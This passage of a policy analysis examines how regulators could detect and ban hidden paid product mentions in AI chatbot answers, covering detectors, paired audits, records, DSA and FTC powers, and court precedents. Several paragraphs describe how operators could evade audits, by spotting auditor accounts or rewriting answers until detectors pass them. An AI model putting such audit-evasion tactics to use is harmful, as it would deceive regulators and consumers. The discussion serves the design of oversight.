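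### Rules elsewhere

Outside North America, general advertising and consumer rules already cover some paid mentions. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices lists conduct that is always illegal, even without proof that it led anyone to buy something. The list includes paid promotion disguised as editorial content in the media and, since 2022, search results that hide payment for a higher ranking. A chatbot that names three kettles in reply to a question is doing something very like a search, though a court would have to decide whether the directive's wording covers it.

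China's internet advertising rules, in force since May 2023, require the label "advertisement" on search results that sellers have paid to rank higher, and on articles and reviews that promote a product and include a purchase link. The second requirement would suit chatbots fairly well, because an inspector can see a link without having to find an advertising contract.

The EU and Chinese rules both predate large-scale advertising in chatbots, and a clear label satisfies both. They would make it risky to hide a paid mention in an answer, but they wouldn't stop a company from selling one openly.

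### Combining the tests

A legislature that wanted to go beyond labels could combine three of the tests. It could forbid an operator from letting its answers name, rank, describe or leave out a seller or its products because the operator, or a supplier of its tools, receives or expects something of value from any seller. Labelled advertisements outside the answer would stay legal, except when shown to users the operator knows are minors. Two exemptions seem necessary, one for a business whose bot sells its own goods under its own name, and one for licences to use a publisher's work that promise credit but no extra prominence. A label would probably be enough for the operator's own products.

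A rule against naming a company because it pays the operator would still allow honest recommendations of advertisers, but a regulator would have to show that money changed the answer. A simpler rule would forbid naming any company that pays the operator. But if buying a labelled ad removed a company from every answer, ChatGPT could no longer recommend the best kettle when its maker advertised, and companies would have to choose between advertising and honest mentions. Markey's ban has a milder form of this problem if regulators read "financial connection" to include ordinary advertising contracts.

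## How could a regulator find and prove a breach?

A regulator would probably need the operator's own records to prove a hidden paid mention. Detection software and outside tests can show which chatbots look suspicious, but not that anyone paid. From January 2027 the European Union will require OpenAI to open parts of ChatGPT to outside inspection. The United States has no comparable ongoing requirement, although the FTC can demand documents when it investigates a company.

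A regulator would first have trouble getting a copy of the evidence. Anyone can watch a film again, but a chatbot may tailor its answer to one user, and normally only that user and the operator have a copy. Complaints, which Quebec's regulator relies on, won't help much either, because most shoppers in the book-buying experiment didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them.

### Software that looks for advertisements

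In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can find advertisements hidden in chatbot answers. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a chatbot fetches web pages before it answers.) They used 44,727 answers from four services, including Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, with about three quarters of the answers for training the detectors. Language models had inserted advertisements into 13,996 of the answers.

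The researchers then acted as advertisers trying to avoid detection. They had language models rewrite the advertisements in four styles, each either open or subtle and either emotional or factual. Some of these models were newer than the ones that generated the training examples. Subtle advertisements were harder to detect than open ones, and factual ones were mostly harder to detect than emotional ones.

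| Detector | Advertisements found, familiar wording | Advertisements found, hardest new wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best language model (ModernBERT) | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Small language model (MiniLM) | 94% | 63% |
| Random forest, a simple statistical method | 91% | 43% |

The larger detectors mostly kept working when the wording changed, but the small ones didn't. This could be a problem if people are to run detectors themselves, because a phone may not be able to run the best one.

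Even a good detector produces many false alarms if hidden advertisements are rare. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers hide an advertisement, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 hide an advertisement and the detector flags 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct.

ModernBERT does much better than this imaginary detector. Its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the answers without advertisements. If 1% of answers contained hidden advertisements, about 82% of its alarms would be correct, but if only 0.1% did, less than a third would be. The random forest wrongly flagged about 5% of answers without advertisements, and with the hardest wording and a 1% rate, only 7% or 8% of its alarms would be correct.

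A regulator could tolerate those false alarms if it used the software only to choose which answers to read. A more basic problem is that the detectors recognise promotional writing, but an honest recommendation can read exactly like a paid one. Heineking and colleagues tested only advertisements that a model had added to a finished answer, and left for later work the harder case, in which payment influences the whole answer as the model writes it. An operator could also run the same detector on its own answers and rewrite them until they passed.

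Still, detectors could help a regulator see private answers. A user could install one on their own device and choose to share the answers it flags, so the regulator would get them without asking the operator for anyone's conversations.

### Paired audits

A paired audit compares a chatbot's answers to the same questions with and without a suspected commercial influence. The auditor counts how often each set of answers names the brand and tests whether the difference is too large to be chance. This doesn't depend on recognising an advertisement in any single answer.

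The number of answers needed depends on the size of the effect. By convention, auditors accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does (statisticians call these 5% significance and 80% power). If the brand appears in a share p₁ of answers without the influence and p₂ with it, each version must produce about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

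answers, where 7.85 follows from the two conventions. For a rise from 10% to 12%, that is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,840. For a rise from 10% to 30%, it is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 60.

| Rise in the share of answers that name the brand | Answers needed from each version |
| --- | --- |
| 10% to 12% | 3,840 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 10% to 30% | 60 |

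Large effects therefore take few answers to detect. Even the smallest effect in the table takes only 7,680 answers in total, far fewer than the 127,000-plus conversations in the August audit of ChatGPT's advertisements. The answers should cover many different questions, though, since asking about one kettle 3,840 times would only show how the chatbot answers that question.

An auditor who doesn't know which brands are paying has to test many of them. If each test has a 5% risk of a false positive, about five of 100 brands that aren't paying would fail by chance. Dividing the 5% risk among the 100 tests fixes this, but raises the number of answers needed from 3,840 to about 9,100. The auditor can use the same answers to test every brand, so the extra work is modest.

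Averages can also hide a practice that affects only some users. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to run 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days around and after the 2024 US election. Each account had one of 14 invented personalities. Accounts with the same personality followed the same instructions, but some showed X a different age, gender or location. Averaged over all the accounts, these details made little difference to the posts X displayed. Within single personalities, significant differences appeared about twice as often as expected by chance, and they varied in direction.

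Suppose a chatbot raised the share of answers mentioning a sponsor from 10% to 30% for one user in ten and kept it at 10% for everyone else. The overall rate would be 12%. An audit of all users would need 3,840 answers from each version, while an audit of the affected tenth would need 60. A regulator could instead split users into ten groups and test each group separately. Ten tests require a stricter threshold, so this takes about 100 answers per group, or 1,000 from each version. It works only if one of the groups matches the users the operator targeted.

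Operators might also recognise the auditors. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during the tests. A chatbot operator could similarly detect accounts that ask hundreds of questions about one type of product and withhold banned advertising from them, so auditors need accounts that behave like ordinary people.

### The version without commercial influence

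A regulator can't do a paired audit from outside unless it has something to compare. If a chatbot names one brand in 30% of its answers about kettles, the brand may have paid, or it may make good kettles that many reviewers praise. Collecting a million more answers would make the 30% figure more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

The simplest comparison is between the chatbot's answers with and without the suspected influence. If the operator put a list of sponsors in the system prompt, engineers could delete the list and ask the same model the same questions. Only the operator can do this, so a regulator would need the power to order the test and observe it.

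Deleting the prompt wouldn't help if the preference came from training. The regulator would then need a version of the model from before the commercial training, which would probably differ in other ways too. A law could require operators to keep old versions for a few years, which would take up some storage.

Outsiders can sometimes make a rougher comparison by checking whether a brand's mentions rose more than its rivals' after it began paying. Somebody must have collected answers before the payments began. If the sponsor's mention rate rose from 10% to 14% while similar rivals' rates rose from 10% to 11%, about three percentage points would need explaining. This would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove that payment caused the rise, because companies often advertise when they launch a product, and a launch also brings reviews that a chatbot may read.

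The two versions being compared must differ only in the commercial influence. Liu ran the messages from the simulated travel audit through six checks for malfunctions. One model refused or hedged in 56% of its messages, and another leaked internal identification codes in more than 80%. An auditor who skipped these checks could mistake a broken chatbot for a biased one. Liu also notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China prohibit this kind of steering without prescribing any way to measure it. A law that set the test in advance would spare regulators from arguing over method in every case.

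### Records

Written records exposed the secret deals behind payola and film placement, and they would probably matter even more for chatbots, since an audit can establish a difference but only a contract, invoice or message can establish a payment. A law could require operators to keep:

- contracts under which a seller, or anyone acting for one, gives the operator money or other value, with the payments made;
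- every version of the system prompt, with the dates of use;
- the advertisements, sponsor lists and commission rates that the software passes to the model;
- the goals used in training, including any reward for clicks or sales;
- the results of tests that compare versions of the chatbot by revenue.

None of these records contains a user's conversation, so the operator could keep them for years with little risk to privacy, and they would take up little space. Logs of the answers are more sensitive, because people tell chatbots about their health and their marriages. For those, a small random sample with personal details removed would be a reasonable compromise.

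An operator that broke the ban would have good reason to get rid of its records. The law should make a missing record an offence, with a penalty as high as the one for the hidden advertisement. It could also require a senior executive to certify each year that no seller pays for a place in the answers, much as health bodies have proposed for film producers. A regulator would still need evidence to prove a certificate false, but the executive would have a personal reason to check what the company was doing.

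Outside tools make a breach harder to prove. If a shopping tool takes a commission to recommend a product to a chatbot, the contract is with the tool's maker rather than the chatbot's operator. The operator could at least record which tools the chatbot used and what they returned, so that a regulator would know whom to ask.

Employees may leak evidence that an operator withholds. In 2021 Frances Haugen released internal documents showing how Facebook's recommendation system amplified divisive posts. The likelihood of a leak depends on how the operator sells influence. A company can't keep an auction secret if it needs thousands of advertisers to bid, but only a few people need to know about a deal with three large sponsors. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to repeat its system prompt, but the model may make up the text, so a regulator would need to check it against the operator's copy.

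### What the EU can demand

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*), and on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were already in this category. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, and the Commission and Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will supervise it together.

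Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) lists the duties in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. The most useful for finding hidden advertising are an annual independent audit, access to internal data for approved researchers, and a public archive of advertisements.

Article 39 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the archive to be searchable and to keep each advertisement until a year after it last appeared. Each entry must show the advertisement's content, on whose behalf it was shown, who paid, when it ran, the main targeting choices and how many people it reached. A regulator could use these entries to list OpenAI's advertisers with dates. It could then check OpenAI's promise that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers by testing whether companies appear in them more often after they start buying labelled advertisements.

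But the archive contains only what the operator puts into it. An operator that secretly sold paid mentions would leave them out. That would breach Article 39, but the regulator would have to discover the paid mentions some other way. The archive also doesn't have to show which answers an advertisement appeared beside.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT its designation under the EU's Digital Services Act covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on the search function, which many conversations don't use. They think the Commission could still examine the chat function as a system related to the search engine, because the Act requires companies to assess the risks of such systems. A company that sold paid mentions only in answers written without a web search would surely dispute this.

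A second gap is that the duty to label each advertisement falls on "online platforms", according to a European Parliament summary, whereas ChatGPT is classed as a search engine. The ban on advertising based on sensitive personal data also refers to "online platforms". EU consumer law would still apply to a hidden advertisement, but national authorities mostly enforce it, rather than the Commission.

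Approved researchers can request internal data if their work helps to identify systemic risks. The group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites, Vermeulen and Lemoine report. Researchers studying paid mentions would have to argue that these mentions are also a systemic risk. That seems reasonable, because the listed risks include harm to fundamental rights. The Act's first article counts consumer protection among those rights, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022).

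The annual audits have so far been less promising than they sound. Companies choose their own auditors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which were published in late 2024. The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as reading policies and interviewing managers, and lacked ways to test how the algorithms behaved.

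Relying on a company's explanations is a poor way to find a bias that the company doesn't mention or hasn't noticed. The paper cites an earlier study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it recommended to test accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although the accounts had never commented on anything. Auditors who accepted such explanations would have certified something false. A chatbot audit should therefore include a paired test, with the uninfluenced version run in front of the auditor.

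### Undisclosed advertisements on TikTok

An audit of TikTok shows how a company can comply with an advertising rule while much of the advertising falls outside it. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested the Act's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. They created pairs of invented users in Germany who shared a gender and an interest, with one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. For ten days in December 2025, they used software to view TikTok for an hour a day on each account. They dropped one pair interested in politics because its videos were too hard to classify, which left 7,095 videos from six accounts.

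The classifier found advertising in 1,346 of the videos. In 55.8% of these, a creator or brand was promoting something without a label. TikTok's own paid advertisements seldom reached the minors and showed no consistent sign of profiling, which the law prohibits. But of the 223 undisclosed advertisements that minors saw, 204 matched the account's interest. The Act doesn't prohibit this because it counts a message as advertising only if the platform presents it "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information", and TikTok received no such payment for these videos.

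The classifier was about 90% accurate. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand, and one agreed with it on 102 of them and the other on 100. The videos came from every category, which is the right way to handle the false-alarm problem because it directly measures how many of the flagged videos were mistakes. However, the classifier relied on signs such as discount codes and product endorsements, and nobody saw a contract, so some of the "undisclosed advertisements" could have been unpaid praise.

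A mention that a chatbot's operator sold would pass the Act's payment test more easily than an influencer's video does, because the operator gets the money. A recommendation that came from an outside tool's commission, or from web pages a seller had paid an agency to write, wouldn't pass more easily.

Audits like this one take a lot of work. The researchers had to keep TikTok from banning the accounts, supervise them continuously and run machines that could analyse video, which limited the audit to a few topics in one country. Text takes far less computing power to analyse. The researchers also broke TikTok's terms of service, which forbid automated accounts, and relied on a provision of the Act that protects research into systemic risks. Morosini's group in the United States had to rely on a 2018 court decision and advice from a law clinic. A chatbot law should give auditors a clear right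 to use test accounts, or companies could stop an audit by closing the accounts.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC doesn't need a new law to pursue some hidden advertising, because it already enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. OpenAI has publicly promised that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers. If it secretly sold mentions in those answers, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive, which would be simpler than proving that the mentions themselves misled anyone. A company that had made no such promise could contest a case more easily, although under the FTC's endorsement guides, people who are paid to recommend a product should already disclose the payment.

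The FTC can also order companies to hand over documents and figures. If chatbot operators had to report all payments from sellers each year, broken down by type, as cigarette companies report their marketing budgets, the FTC could see whether money was moving from labelled boxes into less visible forms of advertising. This would cost the government little, and the large operators must keep such accounts anyway.

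Penalties for a first offense are weak. A company that deceives customers for the first time usually agrees to an order to stop and pays no fine, unless it has also broken a specific rule. If it later breaches the order, it can owe more than $50,000 for each breach. An operator might therefore treat its first case as a warning. Magaziner's bill would have the FTC write regulations for chatbots, which could allow fines for a first offense.

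Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. FTC staff warned in 2023 about advertising that children can't tell from other content, and later about companies exploiting people's attachment to chatbots. Both warnings are no longer on the FTC's website, according to Markey (2026), who cited archived copies. In a January letter, Senator Markey asked OpenAI whether any commercial agreement would influence how ChatGPT is trained or recommends products, and whether the company had tested its recommendations for manipulation. Those are the right questions, but OpenAI doesn't have to answer a senator's letter as it would an FTC order.

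### Which method finds which breach

The methods differ most in how they handle influence that leaves no recognisable advertisement in the text.

| Breach | Detection software | Audit from outside | Operator's records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisement added to a finished answer | Good | Good if it happens often | Good, if the operator kept both versions |
| Sponsors named in the system prompt | Uncertain | Good if the effect is large | Good: the prompt names them |
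| Preference trained into the model | Poor | Poor without an earlier version | Training goals and contracts |
| Commissions that influence recommendations | Can find the links | Can compare sellers with high and low rates | Rates and revenue tests |
| Advertisement from an outside tool | Uncertain | Good: auditors can query open tools directly | Poor: the tool's maker has the contract |

A regulator could sensibly start by using software to screen thousands of answers, which takes very little money, and then run a paired audit of the worst-looking chatbots, which might occupy a small team for a few weeks. It would want evidence from these methods before demanding records, which takes lawyers and engineers and may lead to a court fight. But these methods may not detect a preference trained into the model, and the regulator would then have to rely on routine inspections or a whistleblower.

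### What penalty would deter

As with tobacco fines, the penalty has to make up for the breaches that go unpunished. Suppose an operator expected to make $200 million a year from hidden mentions for three years, with a one in four chance of detection. A fine would have to reach $2.4 billion, four times the $600 million profit, to deter it.

The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Hetzscholdt 2026, *EU designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox for enhanced Digital Services Act scrutiny*). For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $1.2 billion. If a ban on paid mentions had the same ceiling, the fine would deter this operator only if the chance of detection were at least one in two. Better detection can therefore deter as effectively as a bigger fine, and requiring operators to keep records is probably the cheapest way to improve it. A legislature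 could also make the operator give up its profits from the breach.

Advertisers should face penalties too, because they know exactly what they bought. Most of OpenAI's advertisers are probably too small for a fine based on turnover to mean much, but a one-year ban from advertising on any large chatbot would hurt them. The first advertiser to report a deal could be exempt from the ban. Each advertiser would then have a reason to report before the others did, and the operator would have to worry that any of them might.

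## Would a restriction survive in court and in politics?

A ban on advertising to minors in chatbots would probably survive in court in Canada, the United States and the EU. A ban on paid mentions has a reasonable chance, depending mainly on whether the government can show that paid mentions mislead people even when labelled. A ban on all advertising in chatbots would probably fail in North America. A restriction may be politically easier to pass now than later, because OpenAI still earns little from advertising and has already promised not to sell its answers.

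### Canada

Canadian courts count almost any attempt to convey a meaning, including advertising, as expression, and they make the government justify any limit on it. Under a test from 1986, the government must show that its goal is important, that the law is rationally connected to the goal, that the law limits expression as little as reasonably possible, and that its benefits outweigh the harm to expression.

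The toy company Irwin Toy challenged Quebec's ban on advertising to children as a violation of freedom of expression. In *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the ban limited expression but upheld it by three votes to two, because the ban protected children from manipulation. Milder options existed, but the majority would not require legislatures to "choose the least ambitious means to protect vulnerable groups". The majority also rejected the argument that Quebec's rules were too vague. Quebec had at first exempted the law from this kind of challenge, which the Canadian constitution allows for five years at a time, but it let the exemption lapse in 1987.

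Canada's Parliament did worse with its 1988 ban on nearly all tobacco advertising. After a seven-year fight, the Supreme Court struck down the advertising provisions by five votes to four in *RJR MacDonald Inc. v. Canada Attorney General* (1995), according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Tobacco Advertising Ban Unconstitutional*. The Global Health and Human Rights Database's summary says the government could not show that a total ban would reduce smoking more than a partial one, and had no evidence that tobacco logos on other goods led people to smoke. Saffer and Chaloupka's comparison of partial and comprehensive bans came out four years after the ruling, too late to help the government's case.

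Parliament then passed a narrower law, which a unanimous court upheld in *Canada (Attorney General) v. JTI-Macdonald Corp* (2007). It let companies advertise facts and brand characteristics to adults, for example in publications with at least 85% adult readers. It banned lifestyle advertising, advertising that appealed particularly to young people, and misleading advertising. This time the government also presented a great deal of evidence. The judges accepted that on a complex social problem Parliament may choose any of several reasonable solutions, even if someone can imagine a less restrictive one.

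The tobacco law at issue in the 2007 ruling exempted works of art and science that showed tobacco, unless someone had paid for the depiction. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that the main target was product placement, and that a ban on paying for a brand to appear in a commercial scientific work aimed at consumers would clearly be justified. That is close to a ban on paid mentions in chatbot answers, although the court gave tobacco advertising little weight because the product is so harmful.

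The court also upheld a ban on promotion "likely to create an erroneous impression", even if every word is true. Its examples were labels such as "100% Canadian tobacco", which led smokers to infer that a cigarette was healthier. An unlabelled paid mention in a chatbot's answer is similar because a true sentence about a kettle gives the false impression that nobody paid for it.

The judges were stricter about vagueness. They warned that an unclear ban on speech may lead people to say nothing at all. That is also the main danger of applying the tobacco treaty's aim-or-effect test to chatbots.

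### The United States

American courts upheld the ban on cigarette commercials at a time when advertising had little constitutional protection. In *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), six radio companies argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech. A federal court in Washington ruled against them two to one. It said the stations could still say whatever they liked about smoking and had lost only "an ability to collect revenue from others for broadcasting their commercial messages".

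The stations also complained that the law treated them worse than newspapers, which were gaining cigarette advertising revenue. The court replied that a legislature may address one part of a problem at a time. It also saw a difference between the media, because a small child can follow a commercial but not a printed advertisement, and a listener hears a jingle without choosing to. A similar argument could be made against paid mentions in chatbot answers, which a reader can't skip without skipping the answer. But the court relied partly on public ownership of the airwaves, which chatbots don't use.

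The US Supreme Court began to protect ordinary advertising in 1976. In 1980, in the Central Hudson case, it struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities, which the state had defended as a way to save energy. The ban also stopped utilities from promoting devices that used less electricity, so it was broader than its purpose required. The case produced a four-part test:

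1. The speech must qualify for protection, which misleading advertising and advertising for illegal products don't.
2. The government's interest must be substantial.
3. The law must directly advance that interest. The harm has to be real, and the law has to reduce it to a material degree.
4. The law must not restrict more speech than necessary. Later cases read this as a reasonable fit, so it needn't be the mildest option anyone can think of.

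*Lorillard Tobacco Company v. Reilly* (2001) shows how demanding the last two parts are. Massachusetts had banned outdoor advertising of cigars and smokeless tobacco within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. The US Supreme Court accepted that such advertising encouraged children to use tobacco, but struck down the ban as too broad. Each 1,000-foot circle covers about a ninth of a square mile, so nine schools and playgrounds spread over a square mile could close most of it to advertising. The ban also covered signs of any size, signs inside a shop that were visible from the street, and spoken statements. In some places, it would have left almost no outdoor advertising to inform adults, who could lawfully buy the products.

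A second rule required advertisements in nearby shops to be at least five feet above the floor. The court found that this wouldn't help, because some children are taller than five feet and the rest can look up. It upheld rules that kept tobacco behind the counter, because those regulated how shops sold it and left companies plenty of ways to communicate.

Constitutional protection for advertising has probably grown since that case. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* describes how Justice Clarence Thomas argued in it for stronger protection of commercial speech. In 2011 the court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records in drug marketing, and held that a state can't silence truthful marketing on the grounds that it persuades people.

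### The European Union

The EU's Court of Justice annulled the first tobacco advertising directive in October 2000 because it exceeded the EU's powers. The EU can pass laws that help trade between its members, but the treaties barred it from harmonising national health laws. Germany argued that the directive was really a health law. The court accepted that different national rules could obstruct the sale of magazines across borders, so the EU could regulate advertisements in them. But it found that banning tobacco advertisements on hotel ashtrays, parasols and posters did nothing to help trade in those items.

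The second directive, from 2003, covered the press, radio, online services and sponsorship with cross-border effects. Germany challenged it too and lost in December 2006. The court said the EU may use its power over trade even when health is a decisive reason for the law, as long as the law actually removes obstacles to trade.

Chatbots easily meet this requirement, since the same service reaches people in every member country. A single country would have more trouble imposing a ban. In 2023 the court ruled that Austria couldn't impose general duties on online platforms established in other EU countries. A French ban on paid mentions might therefore not bind a chatbot company based in Ireland, while an EU-wide ban would.

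### Is a paid mention commercial speech?

A US court would probably treat a paid mention in a chatbot's reply as commercial speech, and that classification affects how strictly it would review a ban. In 1983 the Supreme Court classified a condom maker's pamphlets about sexually transmitted disease as commercial speech, although they also discussed a public issue. It relied on the combination of three features: the pamphlets were advertisements, they referred to products, and the company had an economic motive. A paid mention also refers to a product and has an economic motive behind it, and the payment is good evidence that it is an advertisement.

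An operator might argue that a sponsored mention is inseparable from the rest of the answer, which deserves full protection. The court rejected a similar argument in 1989 from a company that gave home economics tips while selling housewares at parties in student rooms, because it could have given the tips without selling anything. A chatbot can likewise explain how to make tomato sauce without naming a sponsor's tomatoes.

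Nobody knows yet whether American courts will treat a chatbot's ordinary answers as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to do so at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions. The question matters less for paid mentions, because the sponsor is a business with its own message.

Courts review disclosure requirements less strictly than bans. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision about a lawyer's advertisements, the government may require a business to add purely factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and isn't unduly burdensome. A notice such as "The manufacturer paid for this recommendation" should qualify easily.

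US courts can strike down a required notice that is too burdensome. In 2018 the US Supreme Court blocked a California rule that made unlicensed pregnancy centres put a 29-word notice in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages. A chatbot law that required a notice under nearly every answer, as Magaziner's bill might if read literally, would be open to the same objection. Canada allows far more burdensome notices. Its Supreme Court let the government raise the size of health warnings from 33% to 50% of the main faces of a cigarette pack.

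### How three designs would fare

The table gives rough estimates for a total ban, a ban on paid mentions within answers, and a ban on advertising to minors.

| Design | Canada | United States | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advertising in chatbots | Probably fails | Almost certainly fails | Uncertain |
| No paid mentions in answers | Probably survives | Uncertain | Probably survives |
| No advertising to minors | Almost certainly survives for children, probably for teenagers | Probably survives if limited to known minors | Probably survives |

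A total ban would fail in the United States at the fourth step of the Central Hudson test, because a narrower rule would deal with most of the worry about biased advice. An honest, labelled ad for a meal kit is truthful speech about a legal product, and the government could require chatbots to keep such ads out of their answers. OpenAI already keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers, so a company could cite ChatGPT as proof that the narrower rule works. In Canada, the government would have to explain why a partial ban wouldn't be enough, which it failed to do in the 1995 tobacco case. Its argument would be weaker for chatbot ads, because ordinary products such as kettles don't kill people as tobacco does.

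In the United States, a ban on paid mentions would be easiest to defend when the mentions are hidden. Hidden advertising is misleading, so it fails the first step of the Central Hudson test and gets no First Amendment protection. A ban on labelled mentions would be harder to defend. After the Vermont decision, a state can't justify one simply by arguing that the mentions persuade too well. It would have to show that people remain misled despite the label.

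The book-buying experiment gives some support for that, because even in the labelled version some people gave up their books once they learned how the chatbot had steered them. But a judge could reasonably ask whether a better label would have solved the problem, and nobody has tested one in a chatbot that sells things. A legislature that expects a lawsuit should pay for that test before it passes the law. Canada's two tobacco cases suggest that evidence gathered in advance can determine whether a law survives in court.

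A law could also be easier to defend in court if it forbade operators to accept payment for recommendations and did not mention the words of the answer. American law already does something like this in medicine, where it is a crime to pay someone to recommend goods or services that a federal health programme will pay for. The 1971 decision similarly treated the broadcast ban as a limit on what stations could sell. An operator would argue that paid recommendations are still speech, and a modern court might agree, so this wording improves the law's odds but does not guarantee that it would survive.

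The main lesson of the Massachusetts case for rules to protect minors is to avoid restricting adults by accident. A billboard advertiser can't tell who is looking, but a chatbot operator often has a good idea whether a user is a minor. OpenAI's age prediction uses signals such as stated age, typical times of use and the general topics a person discusses, according to OpenAI's help pages. A rule that applied only to accounts the operator has identified as minors' would restrict adults very little.

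The weaker point is the reason for the ban. Massachusetts was trying to stop children from using something they couldn't legally buy, but a chatbot ad might be for running shoes, which a 17-year-old can legally buy. Quebec's reason, that small children can't recognise or resist a sales pitch, is also less convincing for older children. A ban that covered teenagers would be easier to defend if it were based on their emotional attachment to chatbots and the personal things they tell chatbots.

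### Rules that companies write for themselves

Companies often respond to a threatened law by offering to regulate themselves. In April 1964, three months after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, American tobacco companies adopted an advertising code. It required models to be at least 25 and look it, and it let an outside administrator, a former governor of New Jersey, fine companies up to $100,000. According to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., Congress had substantial evidence by 1969 that broadcast cigarette commercials were still particularly effective at reaching young people. The industry's later promise to stop paying for placement in films also achieved little until the 1998 settlement made it enforceable.

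OpenAI's rules for advertisers are more detailed than the tobacco code was. They also have a better chance of working in one respect, because OpenAI controls the only place where its advertisements appear and can refuse any of them, whereas tobacco companies promised to restrain their own advertising. But OpenAI loses revenue each time it refuses one, and it can change the rules whenever it likes.

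Search Engine Journal reported in August that the rules had changed four times since March. By 20 November, OpenAI's policies listed seven revisions.

| 2026 | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| March | First version |
| April | Medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocks advertisements by default |
| May | Added an explanation of how OpenAI reviews advertisements |
| July | Added rules for advertisers and set out which health and financial categories are eligible |
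| August | Clarified the rules on housing and job listings, then allowed legal services in the United States |
| September | Clarified that OpenAI may refuse advertisements that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |
| November | Added detail on where advertisements may appear and who may advertise |

Most of these revisions clarify or add detail, and some protect users. The current version keeps advertisements out of conversations that show grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. But the two clearest substantive changes, in April and August, both allowed more advertising. Approved American advertisers can now promote credit cards, mortgages, personal loans, health insurance and dietary supplements, though not debt settlement or credit repair. Legal services went from forbidden to allowed within weeks of Search Engine Journal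 describing the rules.

OpenAI's launch announcement, last revised on 11 August, still said that advertisements could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics", although by then they could appear beside some medical advice. In a July test, SE Ranking, a company that sells advertisement tracking, found that ChatGPT showed advertisements on 28.69% of commercial prompts about healthcare, according to Search Engine Journal. Those prompts were shopping questions, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its own rules on personal health conversations.

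OpenAI's US privacy policy also changed. From 30 April, it stated that the company receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with outside marketing partners for advertising elsewhere (PPC Land, *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, 2026). This is compatible with the promise that advertisers never see anyone's chats, but users who remember only that promise would probably be surprised.

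None of these changes affected the rule against letting advertisers influence answers. But the company's view of advertising has already changed a lot. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" in May 2024, according to Tech Report, and the first advertisement ran 21 months later.

### Money and lobbying

OpenAI wants advertising to diversify its revenue before a possible stock market listing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026). PPC Land reports an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026, but the company was probably well behind that target in the summer. In August it was earning about $83 million a month, a pace of $1 billion a year. Even if it had earned that much every month since February, it would have made less than $600 million by the end of August and would have needed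 more than $450 million a month for the rest of the year.

Advertising is also still a small part of OpenAI's business. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, so the August advertising figure is less than 5% of that. A restriction passed soon would therefore cut little of the company's revenue, and the company does not yet depend on advertising. The same restriction would meet much stronger resistance after a few years of growth, once shareholders expect further growth.

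Technology companies have defeated or delayed many rules, and so have advertisers in older industries. In 1978 FTC staff proposed banning television advertising to young children. Broadcasters, toy makers and food companies lobbied against the ban. In 1980 Congress took away the agency's power to adopt such a rule on grounds of unfairness, and the FTC dropped the proposal in 1981. Under Magaziner's bill, the FTC would write the rules for chatbots.

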